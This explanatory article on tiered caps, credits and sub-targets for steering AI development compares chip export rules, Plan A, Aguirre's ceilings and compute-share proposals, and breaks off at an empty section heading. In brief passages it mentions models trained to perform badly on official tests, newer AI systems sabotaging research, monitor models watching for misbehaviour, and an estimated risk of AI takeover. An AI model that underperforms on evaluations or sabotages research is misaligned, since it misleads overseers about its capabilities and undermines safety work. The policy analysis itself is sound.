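# Tiered caps, credits and subsidies for steering AI development toward lower-risk systems

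## What a tiered cap with credits is

A tiered cap with credits is a form of regulation that limits the total amount of a risky activity and treats safer versions of that activity more favorably. Governments have used pieces of it for cars, electricity and motor fuel. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would cap a broad class of risky systems, for instance by limiting the computing power used to train them, and would let developers of safer systems do more under that cap. No government appears to run a complete scheme of this kind for AI, though parts of one have been proposed and chip export rules have used tiers and caps.

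Suppose motorboats on a town's lake cause noise, fuel spills and occasional collisions, so the council sells only 100 passes a day, each covering one trip in a petrol boat. Owners may resell their passes. Electric boats are quieter and leak no fuel, so a trip in one takes only half a pass. Rowing boats need no pass. When passes get expensive on busy days, some owners will switch to electric motors to get two trips from each pass, even though the council doesn't require it.

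The vocabulary of the subject fits this small case.

| Term | Meaning | On the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | A legal limit on the total quantity of a regulated activity in a period | 100 trips a day |
| Permit | The right to use one unit of the capped quantity; it may be tradable | A day pass |
| Tier | A class of systems or developers that faces its own limits or duties | Petrol boats, electric boats, rowing boats |
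| Safer class | The systems or activities that the regime treats better because regulators judge them less risky | Electric boats |
| Counting weight | The fraction of a unit that a safer unit uses up under the cap; zero is a full exemption | One half |
| Credit | A certified unit of safer activity that counts toward compliance and may be sold | A certificate for a logged electric trip |
| Multiplier | A rule that counts one real unit of safer activity as more than one | An electric trip that counts as two toward a hire firm's quota of quiet trips |
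| Sub-target | A minimum share reserved for the safer class inside a wider target or cap | 20 of the 100 passes, for electric boats only |

Credits can have the same effect as a counting weight. Suppose the council charged every motorboat a full pass per trip, then gave the owner a certificate worth half a pass for each electric trip. An owner who used the certificate would be charged a net half pass, the same as under the half weight. But he could also sell the certificate to someone with a petrol boat, and the council would need a harbour master to confirm that the electric trip took place.

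Multipliers usually go with rules that set a minimum. If each hire firm must offer ten quiet trips a week and an electric trip counts as two, five electric trips are enough. A multiplier above one therefore reduces the number of trips needed to meet a minimum, just as a counting weight below one increases the number allowed under a cap. Either way, the total in the council's ledger no longer matches the actual number of trips. If every boat is electric, with each trip counting as half, a cap of "100" allows 200 trips. The same gap arises under European biofuel law, which calls a multiplier of two "double counting".

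### Changing which systems developers build

A plain cap on motorboats only reduces their number. The half pass also changes which boats people buy, and that is why the cap has tiers. The hope for AI is that developers who must ration their training runs will use more of them for systems that regulators judge less dangerous.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is occasionally broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for destructive nanobots (hypothetical microscopic machines) that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could destroy humanity. Governments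 can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, such as vaccines and protective gear against biological weapons.

Bostrom confined his pessimism about bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Training the largest AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so a limit on training is more likely to work than a limit on most software. But a limit on a total makes sense where harm grows roughly in step with the quantity, as it does with the ozone-destroying gases in Bostrom's example. If one AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself, cutting the number of such systems from 20 to 15 would leave most of the danger in place, and a ban (in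 effect a cap of zero) would be the more natural tool.

For years the idea circulated mainly among people who worried about human extinction. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, wrote that the discussion had stayed "within a limited community" and set out to bring it to researchers and policymakers at large. Their working paper, *Differential technology development*, added that some technologies are "low-risk substitutes" for others, which is the basis for a safer class. The precedent was low-emission technology, which gave people another way to get electricity rather than making coal plants safer. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a later peer-reviewed article by Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), named three kinds of technology worth advancing early (defensive, safety and substitute technologies) and applied the scheme to AI and synthetic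 biology. In practice, the scheme requires somebody to foresee what a technology will do and somebody to be able to change its timing. They judged both to be "sometimes viable", a claim that is probably suitably modest.

A tiered cap relies mostly on substitution. This rests on the assumptions that a less dangerous system could do the job a customer wants done, and that a price difference will lead enough developers to build that system. Where no substitute can do the job, the half weight has no effect and the scheme works like an ordinary cap.

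Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones has been difficult from the beginning. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human level) among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could help against other risks, though he acknowledged that it had dangers of its own. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name advanced AI as one of the risks that people now use the same principle to manage. The difficulty also arises within AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks may also speed up offensive capabilities, and how to steer that balance is an open question. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) addresses this problem in cybersecurity by considering which defenders should get access to powerful models, under approaches that range from promoting access to denying it by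 default. These approaches influence who uses a system once it exists, while a tiered cap acts earlier, on what developers choose to train.

Some writers would steer AI development without limiting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. A tiered cap is meant to do both, so it faces the political difficulty of restriction and the technical difficulty of telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

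### Tiers of duties and tiers under a cap

Some AI laws already use a different kind of tier, applying safety rules only to certain developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish a detailed safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires certain developers of advanced models to disclose safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

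These tiers impose duties. A developer that crosses the line must disclose more to the state and take more care, but it may then train as many large models as it can pay for. Its tenth model requires a tenth round of reports and doesn't limit what other firms can train. Under a cap, the tenth model needs permits, which other developers then can't use.

Duty tiers also give a developer little reason to build the safer of two large models. If the two are the same size, the developer files the same documents for either one, and the surest way to avoid the duties is to stay small. The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but that exemption depends on the type of institution, not the model's risk.

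As of mid-November 2026, this description still holds for the main American laws on advanced AI, with one slight exception. On September 9, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, under which the state will designate expert auditors called independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, does not require developers to hire one, but it provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers are unsure what that will mean in court. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

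An earlier draft went much further. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume a developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it showed otherwise. This would have been a substantial reward for certified developers, but it was left out of the law, and the draft didn't limit how many models anyone could train.

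Congress has not yet passed any of the bills relevant here. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (November 18, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would also place duties on the largest developers, but the government could halt a dangerous model only by going to a federal judge. Both proposals include powers to stop a particular model, but neither description mentions an overall cap.

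The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closer to a quantity limit. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause on all training above a compute threshold until a new federal department has staff and safety rules in place. That is a cap of zero with no separate tier for safer systems. After the pause, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, developers would need government authorization for each qualifying model, which is a form of licensing. The bill is in committee, and a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release.

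Another federal bill on Crowell & Moring's list, Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. Subsidies for lower-risk AI could be tied to standards in the same way, but this bill's standards concern energy and water, not how dangerous the models are.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enactments, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision systems. One of them could contain an obscure provision that rewards safer models, so claims about state laws need some caution. A working cap on the training of large models would be much harder to overlook.

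### A fictional regime for the worked examples

This example is invented because no real case exists to calculate with. A country caps training compute at 100 units a year. One unit is 10^26 FLOP, the amount above which California and New York law treat a model as "frontier". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is usually measured by the number of FLOP used to train a model. Permits trade at $50 million a unit. Compute used to train systems in the safer class counts at half weight toward the cap.

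A developer that wants to train an ordinary model with 10 units of compute needs 10 permits, at a cost of $500 million. If the same model qualifies for the safer class, it needs 5 permits and costs $250 million. In general the saving is

saving = (1 − w) × p × q

where w is the counting weight, p the permit price and q the compute in units. Here that comes to 0.5 × $50 million × 10, or $250 million. The developer should be willing to spend up to that much on making the model qualify, whether by making it safer or by making it look safer. A firm that received its permits for free faces the same sum, because it could have sold the ones it uses. The price stays at $50 million in this arithmetic, although in a real market it would move with demand.

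For the country as a whole, let x be the ordinary compute and y the safer compute. The cap then requires

x + 0.5y ≤ 100

Developers can use 100 units if they build only ordinary systems, or 200 if they build only safer ones. A mix of 60 ordinary and 80 safer units also meets the cap exactly, for an actual total of 140 units.

A tiered cap can allow more compute and still reduce risk, but only if the safer class is safe enough. Suppose that risk adds up in proportion to compute, and that a safer unit carries a quarter of the risk of an ordinary one. The mix of 60 ordinary and 80 safer units then carries as much risk as 80 ordinary units, a fifth less than a full cap of 100 ordinary units. If a safer unit actually carries four fifths of the risk, the same mix carries as much risk as 124 ordinary units, and a plain cap would have been safer. The two caps carry equal risk when a safer unit has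 half the risk of an ordinary one, because each safer unit counts as half a unit toward the cap.

### The order of decisions

The example of the fictional country assumes several choices that a real designer would have to argue for. These are best considered in order, because each choice narrows the options for the next.

1. What should the cap count, and where do its thresholds go? Training compute is one candidate. Others are the number of models or the compute spent on running them.
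2. Which systems count as safer, and what evidence must a developer bring to show that a system belongs among them?
3. What advantage does the safer class get? It could be an exemption, a reserved share or a multiplier, and a government might add a subsidy paid in cash.
4. How long do the advantage and any unused credits last, given that a system judged safer this year may look ordinary in three?
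5. Who checks the claims, and how does the checker notice when two firms present the same unit of safer compute for credit? With $25 million riding on each unit, some of them will try.

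## Tiered caps already tried or proposed for AI

An American rule on chip exports is the closest any government has come to a tiered cap on AI, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply with most of it. Researchers have since proposed limits on training runs, chips, robots and estimated risk. These designs can be compared by what each one caps, what it protects, what mechanism it uses and who checks compliance. Several favour a class that has little to do with safer AI, such as trusted buyers or efficient software.

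### Chip export rules

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies and chip-making partners could buy unlimited advanced AI chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Switzerland, India and Yemen, fell into a middle tier, where the cap applied.

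Through the end of 2027, each middle-tier country could import chips with the combined performance of 49,901 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick. This was a single total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

Small buyers were one of two groups that got better terms. Each could acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents by notifying the US government, and these chips did not count toward the country's cap. Thirty buyers at that limit could together import more than the cap allowed.

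The other group was trusted companies. A firm from a middle-tier country that passed a security review and cut its supply-chain ties with China could install about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's ordinary cap. Top-tier firms could apply for a one-time authorisation to build in middle-tier countries. American firms had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

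The Commerce Department ran the system and reviewed applicants for trusted status with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Top-tier firms had to meet 19 requirements, including reporting where they installed chips, vetting staff and guarding against theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

These checks addressed the risk that chips or models would end up in China. A firm earned a larger allowance by being secure, regardless of how dangerous its AI systems were. The framework is a precedent for writing a cap with tiers, exemptions and a route to better treatment, but not for deciding which AI systems are safer.

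One of the rule's exemptions may even have favoured riskier behaviour. CSIS points out that the rule put export controls on the weights of advanced models trained on US-controlled chips, unless the developer published them. A developer could therefore escape the controls by publishing a model's weights, which cannot then be recalled. CSIS worried mainly that this would strengthen China's position as the leading supplier of open models, but the incentive to publish is also a problem if some models are too dangerous to release.

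CSIS also expected the rule to cause resentment. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite having supported American security policy, and a group of such countries might decide to build AI technology that depended less on the United States. Defenders of the rule replied that most data centres were in the top tier anyway. But Malaysia was outside the top tier, and its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia gained from the rule, because their companies had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip.

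Critics also complained that the cap would tighten by itself. A fixed allowance does become a smaller share of the world's computing power as everyone else expands. The number of chips allowed also falls with newer models, since an allowance of 50,000 H100s covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. That comparison is slightly misleading, because the smaller number of chips does the same amount of computing.

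In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. As a result, nobody knows whether middle-tier firms would have paid for better security to get the larger allowance.

In January 2026 the same administration set a volume cap of its own when it opened a route for selling certain advanced chips, mainly Nvidia's H200, to China. For each chip product, a seller may ship to China no more than half the total computing performance it ships to customers in the United States. The cap therefore rises and falls with American sales. If American customers buy a million of the chips, the seller can ship up to half a million to China.

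The January rule has no safer class either, though it does impose checks. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that chipmakers must verify who their customers are, certify the physical security of the sites, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance. These checks are conditions of sale, and a Chinese buyer with excellent security gets no extra chips.

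### Permits for chips and robots

Unlike export rules, which limit where chips go, *AI 2040: Plan A* would limit how fast the world makes them. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published this policy proposal in July 2026 as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. Five of the authors put the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 percent, according to Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary on a Japanese consulting firm's website.

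In the story, the two countries pause new training runs in 2029 while inspectors locate the world's AI chips. Training resumes in 2030 under shared rules. AI then begins to run factories, and growth becomes so fast that each side fears being overtaken. In response, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones. They also limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year, and companies trade permits under the cap.

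Under the plan, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032. Permits are so scarce that one robot permit costs about $200,000. Selling all 80 million at that price would raise $16 trillion, more than half of what the American economy produces in a year today. Most of the permit money goes to the public. Hamamoto gives the payment as $45,000 per adult in 2032, or about $12 trillion in total, which is roughly consistent with that revenue. The figures come from the authors' own economic model, which they describe as uncertain.

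Fourfold annual growth is a generous limit, since it would allow production to become 1,024 times larger in five years. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast episode about the plan, give the limit as one doubling a year. They mention it alongside economic growth, so they may mean the size of the economy rather than the production of robots and chips. Or the number may come from a different edition, since the plan has gone through repeated revisions. Either way, the cap limits the rate of growth rather than the total.

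Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has objected to letting so much computing power accumulate. If the agreement collapsed after several years, each country would have far more chips than it has now and could build dangerous AI much faster. The proposed safeguard is called mutually assured compute destruction. Hamamoto explains that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the rival's military. A country that broke the deal would expect to lose its chips. Canadian voters might not accept this arrangement.

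A more ordinary difficulty with the robot cap is that someone must define a robot. A humanoid machine on an assembly line is easy to classify, but a self-driving tractor or a building full of automated shelves is harder. If each permit costs $200,000, manufacturers would have good reason to design machines that do a robot's work without meeting the definition. Confining AI-run industry to special zones helps a little because inspectors can see what happens inside them, but they would still have to decide what to count.

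Dividing the cap between countries would probably be harder still. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots. The United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has, because it would preserve that lead. The plan would give the United States 35 percent of compute and robots, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent, according to Hamamoto, but countries would have no obvious reason to stop bargaining at those numbers. The first agreement could leave out robots, since the early dangers come from chips, but countries might then race to build robots before negotiators set the baseline.

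The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more broadly that the plan has no real decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how governments would make computing visible to one another, but a deal also needs a way to make decisions. Any cap would need one, because somebody must choose each year's limit and settle disagreements over it between the US and China.

#### Exempting chips that cannot train AI

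Plan A's main cap doesn't favour safer machines, because a robot permit costs the same whether the robot packs boxes or works in a virus laboratory. The plan relies on separate rules for safety, including a ceiling on how capable AI systems may become. But one of its small provisions is very close to a tiered cap.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that a developer would currently need to link about 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. Secret training would become more worrying if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double. Governments might then cap the ordinary chips in phones and laptops, with tradable permits, and let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so that they can't train AI.

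The redesigned chips are like the rowing boats in the lake example. They count as zero toward the cap, which gives manufacturers a reason to switch to them. If all manufacturers did, the cap would no longer restrict anyone. At current growth rates, consumer hardware would not reach the trigger until the mid-2030s, so there is time to find out whether such a chip is possible. Chipmakers have a record of redesigning products to fit just inside export thresholds, and they could similarly design a chip that passes the test but still trains AI.

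#### Inspectors and the objection from surveillance

Plan A assumes that the two governments don't trust each other. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how each would send auditors to the other's chip factories to make sure that new chips go only to licensed data centres. Auditors would also monitor the data centres, using equipment that might take a year or two to develop. He gives an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The plan depends on finishing before a hidden project using the remaining 1.5 percent could become decisive, which he says would take more than a decade.

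The plan requires a lot of inspection, and some readers compared it to a global surveillance state. Alexander, who helped write it, argued in the later essay on chip regulation that factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors, much as companies that make or sell controlled drugs such as Xanax already do. He guessed that chipmaking would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. People with ordinary laptops would notice nothing, because an H100 costs around $40,000.

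The reply is fairly convincing for chips, because a few large companies make them. It is less convincing for 80 million robots. Alexander also concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in one way, by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Others think the plan inspects the wrong thing. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement by AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that researchers might find a learning method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, in which case no limit on data centres would help. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research instead. In one reply, a commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would mean that a cap on chips would slow research as well. In another, a commenter pointed out that restricting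 what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems are. The disagreement is mainly about how much progress depends on large experiments.

The most basic objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees but accepts that anyone who holds that view should oppose the plan. Capping an entire economy's robots is worth the cost only if the danger is very large.

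### Favouring weak systems or efficient ones

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps on individual AI systems. No developer could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The training cap equals ten units in the fictional regime of the previous section.

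These caps apply to individual systems and don't limit the total, so a developer could train fifty models of nine units each without breaking the rule. A per-system cap may suit the danger better than a national total if one very powerful system could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Below the ceilings, Aguirre sorts systems into risk tiers by intelligence, generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and autonomy (how far it acts without human direction). A system weak in all three traits would face no special requirements. Requirements would increase with the number of traits in which a system is strong, and a developer would need a government's approval before training a system strong in all three. Systems above either ceiling would be illegal until countries agreed to raise it.

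These tiers resemble the duty tiers in New York and California, but they depend on a system's properties instead of its developer's revenue. Aguirre adds a reward through liability law. Developers of powerful, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, while developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would get a safe harbour from this stricter liability. A company could build a very capable protein-design system and stay in the safe harbour because the system can do nothing else.

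Of these proposals, Aguirre's comes closest to defining safer AI. Its safe harbour is very valuable to a company that expects lawsuits over ordinary accidents. It matters less for a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer, where the threat of damages adds little because no company can pay more than it has. A narrow system can still be dangerous: the protein designer could help somebody make a toxin. National authorities would therefore need to look at a system's uses as well as its three traits.

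Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose cap and trade for a different purpose, to make AI more efficient. They argue that AI companies put scale ahead of efficiency because larger models and more data are the simpler way to improve performance. They say that the cost has pushed academics and smaller firms to the margins and that the energy use harms the environment. Their scheme would cap the computing that companies use to run their models. A company that needed less than its allowance could sell the rest to less efficient firms.

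This might well save electricity, but a more efficient model isn't necessarily safer. Suppose two models can both help an attacker break into a power grid, and one needs half as much computation to do it. The efficient one would leave its owner with spare allowances, even though it makes the attack cheaper. Safety measures can also use extra computation, for example when a second model monitors the first for signs of misbehaviour. Under a cap that rewards efficiency alone, this monitoring would use up allowances that the company could otherwise sell. A designer could fix this by not counting safety monitoring toward the cap, but would then have to stop companies from labelling other work as monitoring.

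### Minimum shares for safety work

A government can set a sub-target for research that might make AI systems safer, instead of favouring safer systems directly. In a 2024 *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and two dozen other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The article put no limit on total research spending, so a company could meet the target and still spend more every year on making its models more powerful.

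OpenAI had already made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by then, so if its computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

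OpenAI apparently never delivered even that amount. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the safety team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to its 20 percent. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get computing power. No outside auditor could have confirmed or refuted *Fortune*'s account, because OpenAI had made the promise, controlled the chips and kept the records.

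AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes making such shares compulsory. AI companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change, since leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, according to Hamamoto's report of September testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director.

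The two minimums together cap the share left for everything else, but not the total amount. A company that doubled its data centres could double its capability research and still comply, which is one reason the proposal has the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the percentages.

The hardest part is telling safety research from capability research, since a technique that makes a model more obedient usually makes it more useful too. The proposal largely avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the results of everything they do with the safety share, along with most of the code. A company that used the share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Auditors with extensive access to the company would mainly check whether it had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

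Publication also has a drawback. A company won't want to reveal its best methods, so it may run its published experiments on older code, and the results may then have little bearing on its newest models. Under the proposal, the share would start at 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it, and rise to 25 percent once the arrangement seems to work. The proposal's modelling assumes that the full safety share would still advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of the company's computing power, in effect doubling the 5 percent left for capability research.

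The same document proposes a simple tier based on age. Companies could use AI systems in AI research only if they had finished training at least nine months earlier. The reasoning is that older systems are safer because people have had longer to study them and they are less able to sabotage the research. Auditors can check a date far more easily than a claim about safety. They would still have to decide which activities count as AI research, and older systems aren't necessarily harmless.

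AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to cap risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a permanent catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers this number only as an illustration. The limit is not strict, since if three companies each ran that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40 percent after 17 months. In the group's example, the assessors estimate that racing at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover, and that the limit could cut this to around 40 percent.

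A cap on risk would reward safer systems without anyone having to list them in advance. If a company switched to a method that used ten times as much computation but was easier to control, its lower risk estimate would let it do more under the cap. Caps on computing power would discourage that switch. But a risk cap would depend on the estimates. No assessor has a record of predicting events that have never happened, companies would press for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. The authors acknowledge the last two problems, and for these reasons they place the risk cap last, after the simpler limits on computing power.

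### The designs side by side

| Design | Cap | Favoured class | Device | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework (2025, withdrawn) | Chips imported by each middle-tier country | Small buyers and trusted companies | Exemption for small orders; separate, larger allowances for trusted companies | US Commerce Department, with three other departments on trusted status |
| US rule on chip sales to China (2026) | Half of the volume sold in the United States, for each product | None | None | US Commerce Department and outside testing laboratories |
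| Plan A, main cap | Yearly growth in robots and computing power | None | Tradable permits | American and Chinese auditors |
| Plan A, consumer chips | Ordinary consumer chips | Chips that cannot train AI | Full exemption | Would need tests of chip designs |
| Aguirre's ceilings | Training compute and running speed of each system | Weak, narrow or passive systems | Lighter duties and a liability safe harbour | National authorities and courts |
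| Bornstein and Bedi | Computation used to run models | Efficient operators | Tradable allowances | Would need metering of each company's computation |
| Compute shares, AI Futures Project | Share of compute left for capability research | Published safety research and service to customers | Sub-targets | Outside auditors |
| Age rule, AI Futures Project | Use of newer AI systems in AI research | Systems at least nine months old | Exemption | Outside auditors |
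| Risk limit, AI Futures Project | Estimated risk from each company | Any method that lowers the estimate | More room under the cap | Outside risk assessors |
| One-third call (2024) | None | Safety and ethics research | Sub-target | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's pledge (2023) | None | One safety team | Voluntary sub-target | OpenAI itself |

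## Choosing what to cap and where to draw the thresholds

The proposals in the previous section would cap very different things, from chips and robots to the estimated chance of a catastrophe. The choice matters because developers will try to reduce whatever is capped. If that quantity rises and falls with the danger, reducing it also reduces the danger. Otherwise, developers will look for ways to build the same system with less of it.

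### Six things a cap could count

| Unit | How well it tracks risk | How an outsider measures it | How developers escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well among general-purpose models built by similar methods, poorly otherwise | Calculation from the model's design and data, or records of chip use | More efficient methods, copying from larger models, extra compute after training |
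| Compute rate | Loosely, since it shows only how fast a cluster could work | Number and type of chips | Running for longer, or across several sites |
| Chips | Loosely, since the same chips can forecast the weather | Sales records and inspections | Redesigned chips, smuggling, renting abroad |
| Measured capability | Best of the six | Tests during and after training | Choosing easy tests, or doing badly on purpose |
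| Deployment | Well for harms that grow with use | Number of users, or compute spent on running the model | Keeping the model in-house |
| Size of the developer | Indirectly, through what a large company can afford to build | Company accounts | Splitting the company, or building something dangerous cheaply |

A limit on the compute rate restricts how fast a cluster of chips may work. A cluster running at Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second needs about 12 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster half as fast needs about 23, so a rate limit delays a training run without preventing it. The limit restricts a finished system more, because the rate determines how many copies can work at once.

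Chips are easier to count than computations because few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But even a small amount of smuggling can matter. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, includes scenarios for 2026 in which the United States bans all AI chip exports to China. With no smuggling, American companies acquire 31 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If smugglers divert 4 percent of the chips that American companies planned to make, the ratio falls to about 12.

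Measured capability is the closest of the six to what regulators fear, but it is hard to use for a cap because developers need permits before training starts, and nobody can yet forecast reliably what a model will be able to do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) add that testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in a question's wording can change the result. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official tests. Some companies use a compromise called effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now, since researchers don't agree on which performance to measure or when.

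A cap on deployment addresses harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. The EU's AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign that a model has wide reach. But regulators can count users only after release, so a user threshold misses models used internally or stolen before launch.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Training compute became the usual choice mostly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can calculate it in advance, and that a cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a threshold will get a less capable model if its training methods stay the same. Because cost rises with compute, a high threshold also exempts most small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and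 about $70 million for 10^26.

They make the more modest claim that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because the links between the two are imperfect. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. They therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter. The regulator would look more closely at any model that crosses the threshold, and the safeguards required would depend on tests of the model's abilities.

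In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that even this relies too much on compute. She shows that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters (the learned numbers in a model). On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

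Hooker also objects to using FLOP as the measure. A threshold treats two models that used the same number of FLOP alike, even if only one received safety training. The rules at the time didn't specify how to count FLOP for a system made of several models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded it by a factor of six but didn't seem to present a different kind of risk. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

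Both sides cite the same estimate that techniques applied after a model's main training run can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Hooker argues that this makes training FLOP a poor guide. Heim and Koessler reply that a regulator can set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, and that some of these techniques work better on larger models, which would keep large models ahead.

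The two positions are closer than they look when a threshold triggers only a notice to the government, but the dispute is more serious for a cap. By Heim and Koessler's own principle, cruder measures should carry milder requirements, and a rule that makes a developer buy $500 million of permits or stops its training run is not mild. They allow stricter rules where a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, and a compute cap would probably have to start at that level.

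### What has changed since 2024

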